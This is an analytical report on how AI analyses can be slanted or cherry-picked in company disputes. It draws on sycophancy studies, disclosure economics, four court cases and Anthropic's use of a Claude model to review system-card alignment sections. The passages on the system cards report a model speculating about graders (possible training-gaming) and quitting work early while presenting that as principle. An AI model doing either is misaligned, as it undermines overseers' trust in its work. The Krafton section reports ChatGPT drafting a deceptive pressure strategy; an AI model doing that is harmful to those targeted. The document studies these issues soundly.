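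A company that asks its own model about its own product could encounter a related bias, in which models grade work more generously when they believe it is theirs. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of the model at release, puts this bias at under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for the newest models and higher for some others. A bias that small would matter only for work very close to a passing mark. But Anthropic was assessing its own models, and a model that grades its own work fairly could still favour its developer's commercial interests when advising on a launch.

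Models may also treat human and automated sources differently. In mid-2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms from 1 to 100 across 27 tasks (*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, 2026). Every model gave human experts a higher average rating, by between 5 and 31 points.

The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from each source, with the real outcomes, and asked which source to bet on. One source had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human and the algorithm were each the better source in half of the trials. Most models now favoured the algorithm, often even when the human had clearly done better. When the predictions were about whether offenders would reoffend, they bet on the algorithm 69.6% of the time.

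Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. These were much better at betting on the stronger source. Their trust ratings were close to neutral on average, but they rated the algorithm above the human more often than the older models had.

An AI asked about a release might have to weigh a safety engineer's unease against automated test scores. The older results suggest that its answer could depend on whether the request described the engineer's expertise or listed her past predictions. The newer results suggest that this inconsistency has shrunk, and that the model that replaces it a year later might favor the other kind of evidence.

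### Newer models and longer documents

Newer models have improved on other measures too. In an earlier study that Klem and Peters describe, ChatGPT's average score for overt praise and similar sycophancy fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. But when ChatGPT-5.3 answered posts whose writers the Reddit community had blamed, about 96% of its replies in the app still validated the writer's feelings or behaviour. Ordinary courtesy may explain some of that, but it doesn't explain why the same model cleared both parties in nearly half of the paired disputes.

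It would also be unfair to compare AI with a perfectly independent adviser, since human forensic experts have been found to lean towards the side that hires them. Colleagues who suspect a model of favouring the head of product can swap the labels and ask again in a new conversation, which is a practical advantage over a consultant who already knows who is paying him.

None of these tests closely resembles preparing a release analysis. Most used short accounts of personal conflicts, often with a Reddit vote as the standard for who was right. An analyst might upload hundreds of pages of test reports, emails and plans by people who disagree with one another. That much material could reduce sycophancy by giving the model more to rely on than the user's wishes. It could also make a slanted answer harder to spot, because a two-page summary has to omit almost everything and each omission can look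 reasonable.

Klem and Peters also started every conversation with no history, while consumer apps may remember earlier conversations. After two weeks of argument, the head of product might already have used the same account to draft several memos in favour of the launch. Those conversations could then give the model good evidence of the answer she wanted, even if her final request was even-handed.

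## How much a commissioned analysis proves when one side controls it

Even a model with no sycophancy can serve one side of a dispute if that side can ask it several times and choose which answer to circulate. Tests of the model wouldn't reveal this slant, because it comes from how that side chooses the answer.

### Asking until the answer is favourable

Suppose the leadership group in the invented company thinks the new product has a 50% chance of being ready. Each run of the AI analysis returns "ready" with probability a if the product is ready and b if it isn't. The ratio a/b, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly one "ready" answer supports readiness. If a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the ratio is 2.33, so one "ready" answer changes the odds from even to 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%.

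Now suppose the head of product makes up to n independent runs and circulates a favourable one if she gets it. Her colleagues will see "ready" unless every run disappoints her, so the ratio becomes

[1 − (1 − a)^n] ÷ [1 − (1 − b)^n].

| Runs she is willing to make | Chance of getting a "ready" if the product is ready | Chance of getting a "ready" if it isn't | Probability of readiness, given the "ready" she circulates |
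|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% | 64% |
| 3 | 97% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 51% |

A colleague who assumes she ran the model only once will arrive at 70% in every row. Although each run was fair and she didn't alter the answer, the best of five is weak evidence because she would probably have got a favourable analysis even if the product weren't ready.

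In the invented case, she made three runs, and the first two gave hedged answers. If a hedged answer counts as not returning "ready", a colleague who saw all three should multiply the odds by (0.3 ÷ 0.7)² × (0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.43, which lowers the probability to 30%. Someone who saw the same forwarded analysis but knew only that she was willing to try three times should put the probability at 60%.

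### When the runs are not independent

Real runs resemble one another, as Klem and Peters found when they repeated their requests. If every run gave the same answer, asking again would not help the head of product, and a favourable result would be worth 70% however often she asked. If there were a 50% chance that her five answers were identical and a 50% chance that they were independent, the best of five would be worth 60%.

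This protects her colleagues only if she keeps repeating the same request. After a disappointing answer, most people reword the question, which may change the verdict. She can also learn from disappointing answers what to leave out. If a hedged answer focuses on the unfinished tests, she can remove the document that mentions them.

Changing the file this way alters a and b themselves. If the AI reads only the completed tests, it might return "ready" 95% of the time for a ready product and 85% for an unready one. A single run would then raise the probability that the product is ready only to 53%, less than the best of five runs on a fair file would. A colleague who asked how many times she had run the analysis would be reassured by her truthful answer that she had run it once.

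Correlation between runs can also mislead colleagues who see all of them. Five independent "ready" answers on a fair file would raise the probability to nearly 99%, but five near-copies provide little more evidence than one answer.

### Why silence should count against the commissioner

Economists have studied a similar problem with sellers, who know more than buyers and can choose what to reveal. The classic papers are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose a seller can withhold facts about quality but can't fake them, and buyers know he has them. A seller with the best product will show the proof. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has something less than the best and offer him less, which gives the seller of the second-best product a reason to show his proof too. The same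 reasoning applies to each lower level of quality, until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling, and it protects buyers because they are suspicious of sellers who stay silent.

The same suspicion could protect the leadership group. If everyone knew that the head of product had run the analysis five times and she showed only one result, her colleagues should assume that the other four went against her. On the earlier figures, the probability of readiness would fall to 7%, so she would do better to show any other favourable results she had.

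But unravelling depends on readers knowing what there is to withhold. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), a furnace salesman shows a chart in which one model has the lower lifetime cost. The customer can ask about the other furnaces because she can see them in the shop, but a director who receives an AI analysis can't see whether the AI was run more than once. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling can break down when the audience doesn't know what the speaker knows. If the head of product offers no second analysis, she may be hiding one or may never have asked for one.

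Directors therefore have to guess how many analyses were run, and a sensible guess depends on how easy it is to get another. A second consultant's report takes weeks and a fee, so a director who receives one can reasonably assume that few others were withheld, whereas a second chatbot run takes only minutes. If she judges the AI analysis by her experience of consultants, her estimate will end up near 70%. If she thinks one run and five runs are equally likely, it should be 60%, and the more easily she thinks the head of product could have tried again, the closer it should stay to 50%.

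In the model in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), hidden experiments cause trouble only if the reader doesn't know how many the sender could have run. The paper uses "naive belief" for what a reader would conclude by assuming the sender has disclosed everything, which is 70% in this example. If everybody knows the limit, the sender can use up every remaining attempt, even on experiments that reveal nothing, and show all the results to prove that none is missing. Nobody in the invented company knows of such a limit on the head of product's chatbot account.

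A reader can also demand more evidence. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) gives the example of a girl who wants to go to a party and tells her parents that Ann and Susan are allowed to go. Her parents may reasonably suspect that she asked other friends too. They could insist on more names, which are harder to collect if the party is unsafe. On the figures above, collecting three "ready" answers takes about four runs on average for a ready product and ten for an unready one. When runs are expensive, the owner of an unready product will often give up, so three favourable results are convincing.

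Felgenhauer and Schulte show that persuasion becomes impossible if the sender can present only a limited number of results and either has a lot at stake or can experiment cheaply. The head of product forwards a single analysis, cares a great deal about the launch, and can rerun the request for almost nothing. If their model fits her case, fully rational directors would ignore her analysis. They could still learn something from the same document if it came from a colleague with no preference about the launch date, because that colleague would have had less reason to keep rerunning the request.

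Secrecy can benefit suspicious readers. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, found that a sender who experiments in private persuades less often than one who experiments in public, and that the receiver gets better information. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) explains why, using the example of a professor who wants to impress a dean. The dean discounts a single good result because the professor would have hidden a bad second one. The professor therefore does better to start with a more demanding experiment, one whose success leaves him no reason to run another.

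So the head of product gains from secrecy only if her colleagues aren't suspicious enough, and laboratory evidence suggests that many people aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld. Directors also get little feedback on release decisions, and their task is harder than the receivers' because they may not know that there is anything to disclose.

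### Human experts and the side that hires them

A commissioned AI analysis can fairly be compared to a hired expert, since lawyers in many trials choose and pay their own experts. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and misled them about who had hired them. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, participants first received free training in two standard risk scales. Three weeks later, each spoke for 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. Only four participants guessed that the case was invented.

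Participants who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average on the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist, than those who thought they were working for the defence. Effect sizes reached 0.85 standard deviations, which is large given that both groups scored the same people's files. Across all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher 29% of the time, whereas ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. The difference was smaller on the Static-99, which Palo Alto University describes as more structured and less dependent on subjective judgement. An AI analysis that scores a release against fixed criteria might likewise leave less room for slant than an open-ended recommendation.

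The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert in the experiment showed the bias. The lawyer also adapted his talk to the side he claimed to represent, so the experiment can't distinguish loyalty to a client from the effect of hearing one side's argument. Since no participants thought the court had hired them, it is unclear which side's scores moved.

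Later research is more mixed. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to create allegiance with letters from opposing parties, which failed. In the paper's own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed a child's allegation of sexual abuse for the defence, for the accessory prosecution, or for the court. The three groups' ratings of the child's credibility didn't differ significantly, but the defence group emphasized evidence against the child's account more than the prosecution group did. A reader who compared only the conclusions would have missed this difference. A director reading a two-page analysis of a release could likewise miss a slant in which facts it includes.

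Murrie and colleagues assigned experts to sides at random, which removed the bias that selection can add in real trials. Lawyers may choose sympathetic experts, or call only those whose findings help. Neal (2016) showed in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* that experts also choose which side to work for. Of 206 forensic psychologists in the United States, 18 would take death-penalty cases from the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse.

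A lawyer who drops an unhelpful expert and hires another is doing what the head of product did with her first two runs. But the lawyer has to pay each expert, and the discarded one remembers what she concluded. Rerunning a chatbot costs less and can be done without anyone else knowing the earlier results.

### What each remedy would repair

The two sides could agree on the question and the file before anyone consults an AI. The file would then include the unfinished tests, though not facts that neither side knows. Including those tests matters more than the number of runs if leaving them out makes an unready product look ready. But agreement takes time, and the sides may end up repeating their original argument, because much of their dispute is over whether to ask for reasons to block the release or for what six more weeks might uncover. The head of product could also try several draft questions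 in private and propose the one that gives the answer she wants. Choosing the AI model only after both sides have approved the file would make this less useful to her.

Disclosing all the runs deals with selective reporting. In the invented case, it would reveal the two hedged answers and lower a director's estimate from 70% to 30%. Someone has to read the extra answers, and the sides need to agree beforehand what counts as "ready". The larger weakness is that colleagues can't tell whether a log is complete. People can use a personal account or delete a chat, as happened in a court case involving the game company Krafton. Even a legal duty to disclose may not be enough. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 40.9% of 4,209 clinical trials required to report results to the US drug regulator within a year did so on time. It would be safer for someone outside the dispute to make an agreed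 number of runs and for the leadership group to disregard any others, though this wouldn't correct a slanted question or file.

A quicker check is to ask the same model to make the case for waiting. If it recommends release under one brief and delay under the other, its recommendation follows the brief and the directors should give it no weight. An answer that goes against its brief is more informative. Suppose a model asked to argue for delay still concludes "ready" 30% of the time for a ready product and 5% of the time for an unready one. That conclusion would raise the probability that the product is ready from 50% to 86%.

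Writing the opposite brief takes only a few minutes and may bring out arguments that the original analysis left out. But both versions can repeat the same factual mistake, and two equally fluent documents may make a lopsided case look balanced. Directors also can't assume that asking a single analyst to weigh the alternatives would be an adequate substitute. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants compare competing hypotheses in a matrix, a method designed for intelligence analysts, and found no significant effect on the participants' ratings or the evidence they selected.

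Consulting models from several developers guards against one model's quirks and its developer's interest in the outcome. For an AI company, this could be a serious problem because it would mean sending confidential test results to competitors. The sides would also have to name the models in advance. Otherwise, the head of product could consult eight and report only the three that agreed with her.

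Agreement between models is easy to overrate. If three models made independent errors, three "ready" answers would raise the probability that the product is ready to 93%. But the models read the same file and probably learned from much of the same text. Suppose that one in five unready products has a flaw that every model misses, perhaps because none of the completed tests could detect it. Then even if every model always recognized a ready product, unanimous approval could raise the probability to at most 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2), or 83%, and adding thirty more models would not change that limit.

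English civil courts have a procedure that covers more of the commissioner's choices. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a court can order that a single joint expert give the evidence on an issue. Each side may instruct the expert but must send the other side a copy of its instructions. If the sides can't agree on an expert, the court can decide how to select one. The expert's duty to the court overrides any obligation to the people paying, and the sides normally share liability for the fee.

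The invented company could copy this by having the safety team and the head of product appoint an outside engineer together, with the leadership group choosing if they disagree. Neither side would then control the question, the file or who sees the report. The engineer could use an AI, but could also ask for the unfinished tests and would have to defend the conclusions in person. This is the most thorough remedy and the slowest. A three-week assessment would give the safety team half the delay it wanted, so the head of product might see the procedure itself as a concession.

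A joint expert can still be wrong, and if the parties rely on only one, they won't learn how far a second might have disagreed. *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini, 2013) describes a system in Hawaii in which the court appoints all three of a defendant's evaluators. When they disagree, allegiance to one side is unlikely to be the reason, and the court at least learns of the disagreement. The company could pay for three engineers, but they would be better able to estimate how often the product will fail than to decide how much failure the company should accept.

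## Court records of company disputes in which one side consulted a chatbot

Colleagues who receive a commissioned AI analysis rarely see the request behind it. Courts sometimes do, because they can order people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Four cases from 2026 show how people used chatbots in real disputes, including one about a release date.

### The release of *Subnautica 2*

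In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million upfront and promised an earnout of up to $250 million more if the studio's games sold well enough by the end of 2025, a deadline the sellers could extend by six months. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million. The contract also left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, in control of the studio's operations, including launches. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, which the contract defined narrowly.

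These terms made the release date worth a lot of money. The studio planned to launch *Subnautica 2* in August 2025 in "early access", selling an unfinished version and improving it with players' help. Krafton's finance team forecast that a launch then would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, which corresponds to revenue of about $131 million under the contract's formula. Sales after the deadline would add nothing to the payment.

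According to Vice Chancellor Will's (2026) opinion for the Delaware Court of Chancery in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, told Cleveland on 20 May 2025 that the payment could reduce the studio's book value and that he would have to answer for it. Kim asked whether there was "a need to rush the release". Cleveland replied that delay added risk and that it was better to launch early and improve the game from there.

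At a review a week later, some Krafton executives said the game wasn't ready because it lacked "freshness" and "volume". But Krafton's creative director favoured going ahead with early access that year, and an employee assigned to support the studio told a colleague he was starting to think that people wanted "excuses to not pay the earn outs".

On 2 June, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that dismissing the studio's leaders, even with cause, probably wouldn't remove the earnout and could expose Krafton to a lawsuit and damage its reputation. Kim then consulted ChatGPT and complained to Park that it "starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out".

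At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X, which was either to negotiate a deal on the earnout or to take over the studio. When he asked what to do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT wrote a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". It advised Krafton to tell the public that it was protecting quality and fans' trust, lock down the rights to publish the game, and prepare materials for a legal defence. It also recommended paying key staff to stay, and mixing threats with incentives so that moderates in the studio would push for a compromise. Kim passed the strategy on to Krafton's head of strategy.

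Will found that Krafton followed most of the advice over the next month. It posted a message to fans on the studio's website, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again. It took control of the game's publishing rights on Steam, the largest online shop for the studio's PC games, leaving the studio with no practical way to launch. Its legal department sent the founders a letter of demands. On 27 June, with talks stalled, the head of strategy suggested that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date."

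On 1 July, Krafton dismissed all three leaders. The only reason it gave was their "intention to proceed with a premature release of Subnautica 2". Krafton appointed a new board the same day, and the board resolved that the studio could not release the game in early access without a majority vote.

Once the case was under way, Krafton abandoned that reason and argued that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three leaders had downloaded company data. Will rejected both arguments as pretexts. In March 2026 she made Gill chief executive again, with authority over the launch, and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. She also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of his absence. She did not reinstate the founders, who had already handed day-to-day control to Gill.

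A second phase of the case was to decide whether Krafton owed the sellers money, but it never reached a judgment. 문 (2026) reports in *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* that Krafton announced on 1 July 2026 that the parties had settled and the sellers had withdrawn the suit. Krafton didn't disclose the terms, but Wilson reports in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* that Gill stepped down again and that the game's developers will receive larger bonuses. There is no known appeal against the March opinion.

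### Changing the question

On 2 June, Kim had opinions on the earnout from Park and ChatGPT, and they broadly agreed. ChatGPT's answer could have served as a tiebreaker between Park's view and his own, but it went against Kim, and he set it aside. As far as the record shows, he didn't repeat the question until the answer changed, which would have made a favourable answer worth little. He had asked whether Krafton could cancel the payment, a question about a contract that could be answered no. He then asked what Krafton should do without a deal, which invited a plan, and ChatGPT provided one.

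ChatGPT therefore gave Kim an unwelcome answer and then produced a plan for Kim's side. The first answer would have scored well on a test of whether the model tells users things they don't want to hear. The second wasn't necessarily sycophantic either, since Kim had asked for a one-sided plan, but it was no use as an impartial view of whether the game should come out in August.

Kim's remark that ChatGPT "starts to answer" in this way hints that its earlier replies were more encouraging. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including this chat, so nobody can check. The unwelcome answer is known only because he complained about it in a message to Park.

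It is also unclear how much ChatGPT changed Krafton's behaviour, even though the company's actions matched the chatbot's advice. On 4 June, the head of strategy circulated a draft announcement telling fans that the game would be late and that the founders had not been involved in it. The opinion gives no date for ChatGPT's strategy but introduces it after this draft, so Krafton may already have been planning the public campaign that ChatGPT recommended. A lawyer or consultant might have proposed the other steps.

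Nobody in the case is on record as deferring to an AI verdict because it seemed neutral. Kim shared the strategy with his own side, and the opinion doesn't describe anyone showing it to the studio. Will used Kim's exchanges with ChatGPT as evidence of what Krafton was trying to do. She interpreted the contract using its wording, dictionaries and earlier cases. *From Chatbot to Chancery* (National Law Review, 2026) treats the opinion as a lesson about dismissal clauses and takeover tactics.

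She also did not decide whether the game was ready. She doubted the new board's finding that it wasn't, but held that the contract gave Gill the launch decision regardless of the game's condition. Even an impartial AI analysis of the game's readiness would not have shown who was entitled to decide.

### Two directors against a third

Three directors each owned a third of Lanmar, a Canberra engineering and consulting firm with about 40 employees. Two of them thought the third, Drew Landes, wasn't doing his share of the work, and they asked ChatGPT how to force him out, according to *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* (So, 2026), which draws on a report in The Australian. ChatGPT produced a framework that included a performance management plan, the kind of document a manager uses with a struggling employee. The two directors presented the plan to Landes at a meeting and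 told him that the majority had no confidence in him. He replied in writing that he was a director, not a member of staff, but they carried on.

Justice Ashley Black of the New South Wales Supreme Court found that the pair had oppressed Landes, which in company law means roughly that those in control had treated a fellow owner unfairly. They had cut him out of important decisions and refused to pay him dividends. Black ordered the sale of the whole company. The two directors had not taken legal advice, and Black wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law, because it had treated the dispute as an employment law matter.

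The directors' questions may have caused part of this mistake. Someone who asks how to deal with a colleague who isn't doing his share is likely to get advice about managing employees. Landes had a strong reason to look for a flaw in the plan, and he found a fundamental one. His stake in the outcome was a reason to check his objection rather than dismiss it, and the directors could probably have checked it in one conversation with a company lawyer.

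This case is the closest of the four to the invented dispute over a release, but the two directors had no tie to break. They held two of the three votes and repeatedly outvoted Landes at a meeting in May 2025. The account by So doesn't report that they presented the plan as impartial or told Landes where it came from. Black had to guess whether ChatGPT was used for another document, a resolution. He suspected that one of the directors had drafted it with ChatGPT, partly because the text said "he or she" when every director was a man.

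### A figure with no workings

A Dutch court heard the case of a recruitment consultant who was on sick leave and whose contract was about to end. He had asked ChatGPT whether about €50,000 was too much to seek for leaving, and whether he should open negotiations at about €80,000. Colleagues found the messages on his work laptop, and the firm dismissed him on seven grounds, including doubts about his integrity because he had used ChatGPT.

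On 22 May 2026, the court held that the firm had not justified the dismissal and awarded the consultant about €7,500 before costs. It did not accept the €50,000 figure because it was "unclear on which facts and arguments ChatGPT arrived at this amount". These details come from IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats*, which relies on a report by the news site Fakti.bg. The article gives the sums in pounds, converted back to euros here at its stated exchange rate.

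The same objection would defeat a figure from a human adviser who had not shown how they reached it. But it may be more serious for a chatbot, because the person asking could have supplied the number. The consultant mentioned €50,000 in at least one of his questions to ChatGPT. If he raised it first and ChatGPT merely agreed that it was reasonable, the figure was his own, but only the full conversation could show whether that happened.

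### An expert who asked for the conclusion

The most detailed record of what someone typed into a chatbot comes from a lawsuit that *Expert Witness's ChatGPT Use Highlights New AI Risks* (Shargel, 2026) identifies as Montenegro Enterprises v. 3M Co. The case concerned a 2020 gas explosion that killed three people at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory. Survivors blamed 3M, which had serviced the factory's gas detectors, and 3M's side hired an engineer as an expert witness. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the engineer asked ChatGPT to help him write an "exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M and to show that the company was "0% at fault".

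A lawyer for the survivors discovered the engineer's requests partly by luck. According to Blaze Media's *'Expert witness' humiliated in $61 million lawsuit* (2026), the lawyer noticed during pretrial questioning that one document looked AI-generated. He searched for its text and found the engineer's chat publicly available online. The questioning stopped for three hours while the lawyers collected the prompts. A draft of the report had concluded, as requested, that 3M was 0% responsible.

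The two sides dispute how much of the report came from ChatGPT. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that the survivors' lawyers put it at more than 80%. 3M replied that the engineer had reviewed the facts and reached his own conclusions before using AI as a support tool. His lawyer added that he had studied thousands of documents and had not delegated his opinions, according to Primera Hora's *Controversia judicial por perito que usó inteligencia artificial en informe*.

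If that is true, the engineer used ChatGPT to write up a view he already held; otherwise, he asked it to supply the view as well. His request to show that 3M was blameless is consistent with either account. In both cases, ChatGPT's agreement deserves no weight, because he had told it what to conclude. Any value in the report had to come from the engineer's own judgement.

3M's lawyers dropped the engineer as a witness. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded 24 survivors $61.5 million, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from Arnold & Itkin, a law firm that represented them. 3M could have lost without the prompts, since the firm says this was the third verdict for local people in four trials involving 3M over the explosion. Reports also conflict on whether the engineer gave any evidence at the trial,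 so it is unclear how much the jury knew about his prompts.

The head of product in the invented company advertised that her analysis came from an AI, but this engineer put his own name on the work. He was relying on his standing as an expert, so a belief that AI is neutral would not have helped him.

### Questions a meeting might not ask

None of the three courts that gave reasons appears to have objected to the use of a chatbot in itself. They asked what they might have asked about any adviser. The Dutch court asked which facts and arguments produced the figure. Black considered whether ChatGPT had answered the right legal question. In the Houston case, the survivors' lawyers focused on the engineer's exact instructions.

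The leadership group could ask these questions about the head of product's two pages. Honest answers would show that her question was narrow and that the list of unfinished tests was missing.

Will also compared Krafton's official reason for the dismissals with what its own people had written beforehand. Park had told Kim on about 1 June that she didn't think the game was "in such bad shape", which is hard to reconcile with Krafton being convinced a month later that it had to stop a disastrous launch. A director at the invented company could likewise look up what the product team wrote about the model's readiness before anyone threatened the launch date.

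People in meetings may avoid such questions because they sound like accusations. Asking a colleague for her chat history suggests that she has something to hide. In court, the other side employs a lawyer to ask these questions. In the leadership group, the safety team would have to ask them, and the others could dismiss them as special pleading, much as the Lanmar directors did with Landes.

Courts also have far more evidence than a director does. The Krafton trial record included 1,538 joint exhibits and 17 transcripts of pretrial questioning. Even so, one of the most relevant chats was gone. In Houston, the survivors' lawyers owed much of their success to a page that the engineer apparently didn't know was public. Koebler points out that one side in a lawsuit may be able to make the other hand over its prompts. A director can't do that, and a colleague who says she no longer has the chat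 may be telling the truth.

These courts never had to weigh an AI analysis that both sides had agreed to commission, with a complete file and a full log. Their treatment of one-sided or unexplained output is a poor guide to how they would treat such an analysis. It is an even poorer guide to how colleagues behave, because judges are trained to doubt evidence and hear from an opposing party who wants them to doubt it.

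### Why these records are unrepresentative

Deference to AI verdicts could be common in companies and still rarely appear in court records. A dispute reaches court when somebody refuses to give in and can afford to sue. If colleagues accept an AI verdict as neutral and drop their objections, there is usually nothing to sue about.

The lack of deference in four real cases is almost no evidence that deference is rare, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose one side produces an AI analysis in each of 1,000 company disputes, and the other side accepts it in 600 of them. If one in 100 of the resisted analyses ends up in a published judgment, but only one in 10,000 of the accepted ones, there would be about four court records of resistance and 0.06 of acceptance. Someone who read four such records would have a 94% chance of finding no acceptance in any of them. If the other side had accepted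 the analysis in only 100 of the 1,000 disputes, that chance would be only slightly higher, at 99.6%.

The records also overrepresent failures, because a judge has a reason to mention a chatbot when it led somebody astray. If ChatGPT had told the Lanmar directors that Landes had rights as a part-owner and that they should see a lawyer, they might have bought his shares, and the dispute would not have reached a judge. Journalists then choose the most embarrassing of the cases that remain. Four bad outcomes selected this way can't show that chatbots usually make company disputes worse.

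Settlements also keep some of the evidence from becoming public. If Krafton had settled in 2025 instead of 2026, the public might never have learned that its chief executive consulted ChatGPT.

Disputes over releasing an AI model may be especially unlikely to appear in court records. The *Subnautica 2* case arose because a contract gave the studio's leaders control over launches, and their side could ask a court to enforce it. The safety team in the invented company has no such contract. If the leadership group overruled it based on a two-page chatbot analysis, the team would have no obvious grounds to sue, and the analysis would stay in the company's files.

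## AI analyses in release decisions at AI developers

Before releasing a new Claude model, Anthropic now asks another Claude model to check part of the safety report. This is the best-documented use of an AI verdict close to a release decision, because the company publishes both its request and the answer, whereas the head of product in the invented company circulated only the answer.

### A Claude model checks the safety report

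Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, has a section on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic gave a near-final draft of that section to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and asked whether the draft fairly summarized the company's investigations.

The card doesn't name the person who wrote the prompt, but the prompt refers to "our report", which is how the people whose work was under review would describe it. Mythos Preview's task was to compare the draft with internal discussions and look for misrepresentations, missing concerns and other serious shortcomings, rather than typos. The model could read many of Anthropic's Slack channels, including the vast majority of the discussion about the assessment, and could use helper agents to go through the material.

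Anthropic told the model that it wanted to publish a short version of the verdict and asked it to be as open as possible within three limits. The model had to leave out competitively sensitive information, avoid drawing attention to ways of misusing Opus 4.8, and make only claims that the company could stand behind with some confidence. These limits are sensible for a public document, but the third could exclude a well-founded suspicion that nobody has had time to investigate.

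Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and reported no false statements or signs of bad-faith omission. It also named three gaps, the most important of which concerned a trend in training. Opus 4.8 had increasingly speculated in its reasoning about how automated graders would score its work, and the draft concluded that this hadn't made its outward behaviour worse. Mythos Preview objected that no test looked specifically for training-gaming, in which a model tries to score well instead of doing what the task intends.

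The second gap concerned a habit of stopping work early and presenting this as a matter of principle. Mythos Preview suggested that the authors connect the two sections of the draft that had evidence about it. Finally, it recommended that they confirm that a claim about behaviour late in training came from a check of the version they were about to release.

Anthropic replied that the review was "broadly reasonable" and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming, but didn't mention the other two points. The published card's summary of key findings still states that the trend didn't lead to more unwanted behaviour, without adding that no test targeted training-gaming. Readers who read only that summary will miss the reviewer's main objection, which appears two pages later.

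### An earlier review and a copied one

Mythos Preview had already reviewed the alignment section for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), the prompt used much the same wording, and the model again found the draft fair. It noted that the draft disclosed the three concerns that had received the most attention inside the company, but that some points in the summary were "milder" than the detailed sections or the language that researchers had used during their work.

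The review then described how people had written the assessment under "real time pressure", with less time than they would have liked to resolve some open questions and less evidence from the company's own use of the model than for some earlier releases. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026) quotes the same passage and adds that Anthropic said it broadly agreed with this account of the limitations.

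These comments are more useful to an outsider than a list of missing sentences, because the test results would hardly have revealed the time pressure. The Opus 4.8 review contains nothing similar. The two releases were six weeks apart, so the Opus 4.8 authors may have had more time. The Opus 4.8 card does disclose elsewhere that the company had used the model less before release than it had used Mythos Preview, so the reviewer had no need to list this as a gap.

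The reviews may also differ because Anthropic added a note telling Mythos Preview to avoid discussion of earlier reviews and listing places where it might run into them. Anthropic added the note because the model, when asked for the second review, had come across the first and produced a very similar one instead of working from scratch.

The invented company could have the same problem without noticing. Suppose the head of product saves her analysis on a shared drive, and the safety team later asks an AI with access to that drive for a fresh assessment. If the AI finds her analysis and follows it, the leadership group may take the second document as confirmation of the first, when it is only another version of it.

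The copying also shows that the published Opus 4.8 review was not the first attempt. Anthropic had a good reason to try again and disclosed the problem voluntarily. Nothing suggests that it discarded a harsher verdict. Still, a favourable verdict is weaker evidence when the company that commissioned it could have discarded others. Anthropic's account of the review omits the number of runs, and including it would have settled the matter.

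Anthropic has continued the practice. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, both have a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Repetition may change how people read such a section. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* observes that readers examine the result of an experimental tool carefully but tend to accept the result of a routine one. That observation is about a different method, which looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity. In May, Anthropic still described the Claude review as experimental.

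### A question about the report, not the model

The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, points out that Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether the draft matched the company's internal investigations, not whether it was right about Opus 4.7. If every researcher had overlooked a dangerous fault in the model, neither the draft nor the Slack discussions would mention it, and Mythos Preview could still truthfully call the draft a fair summary.

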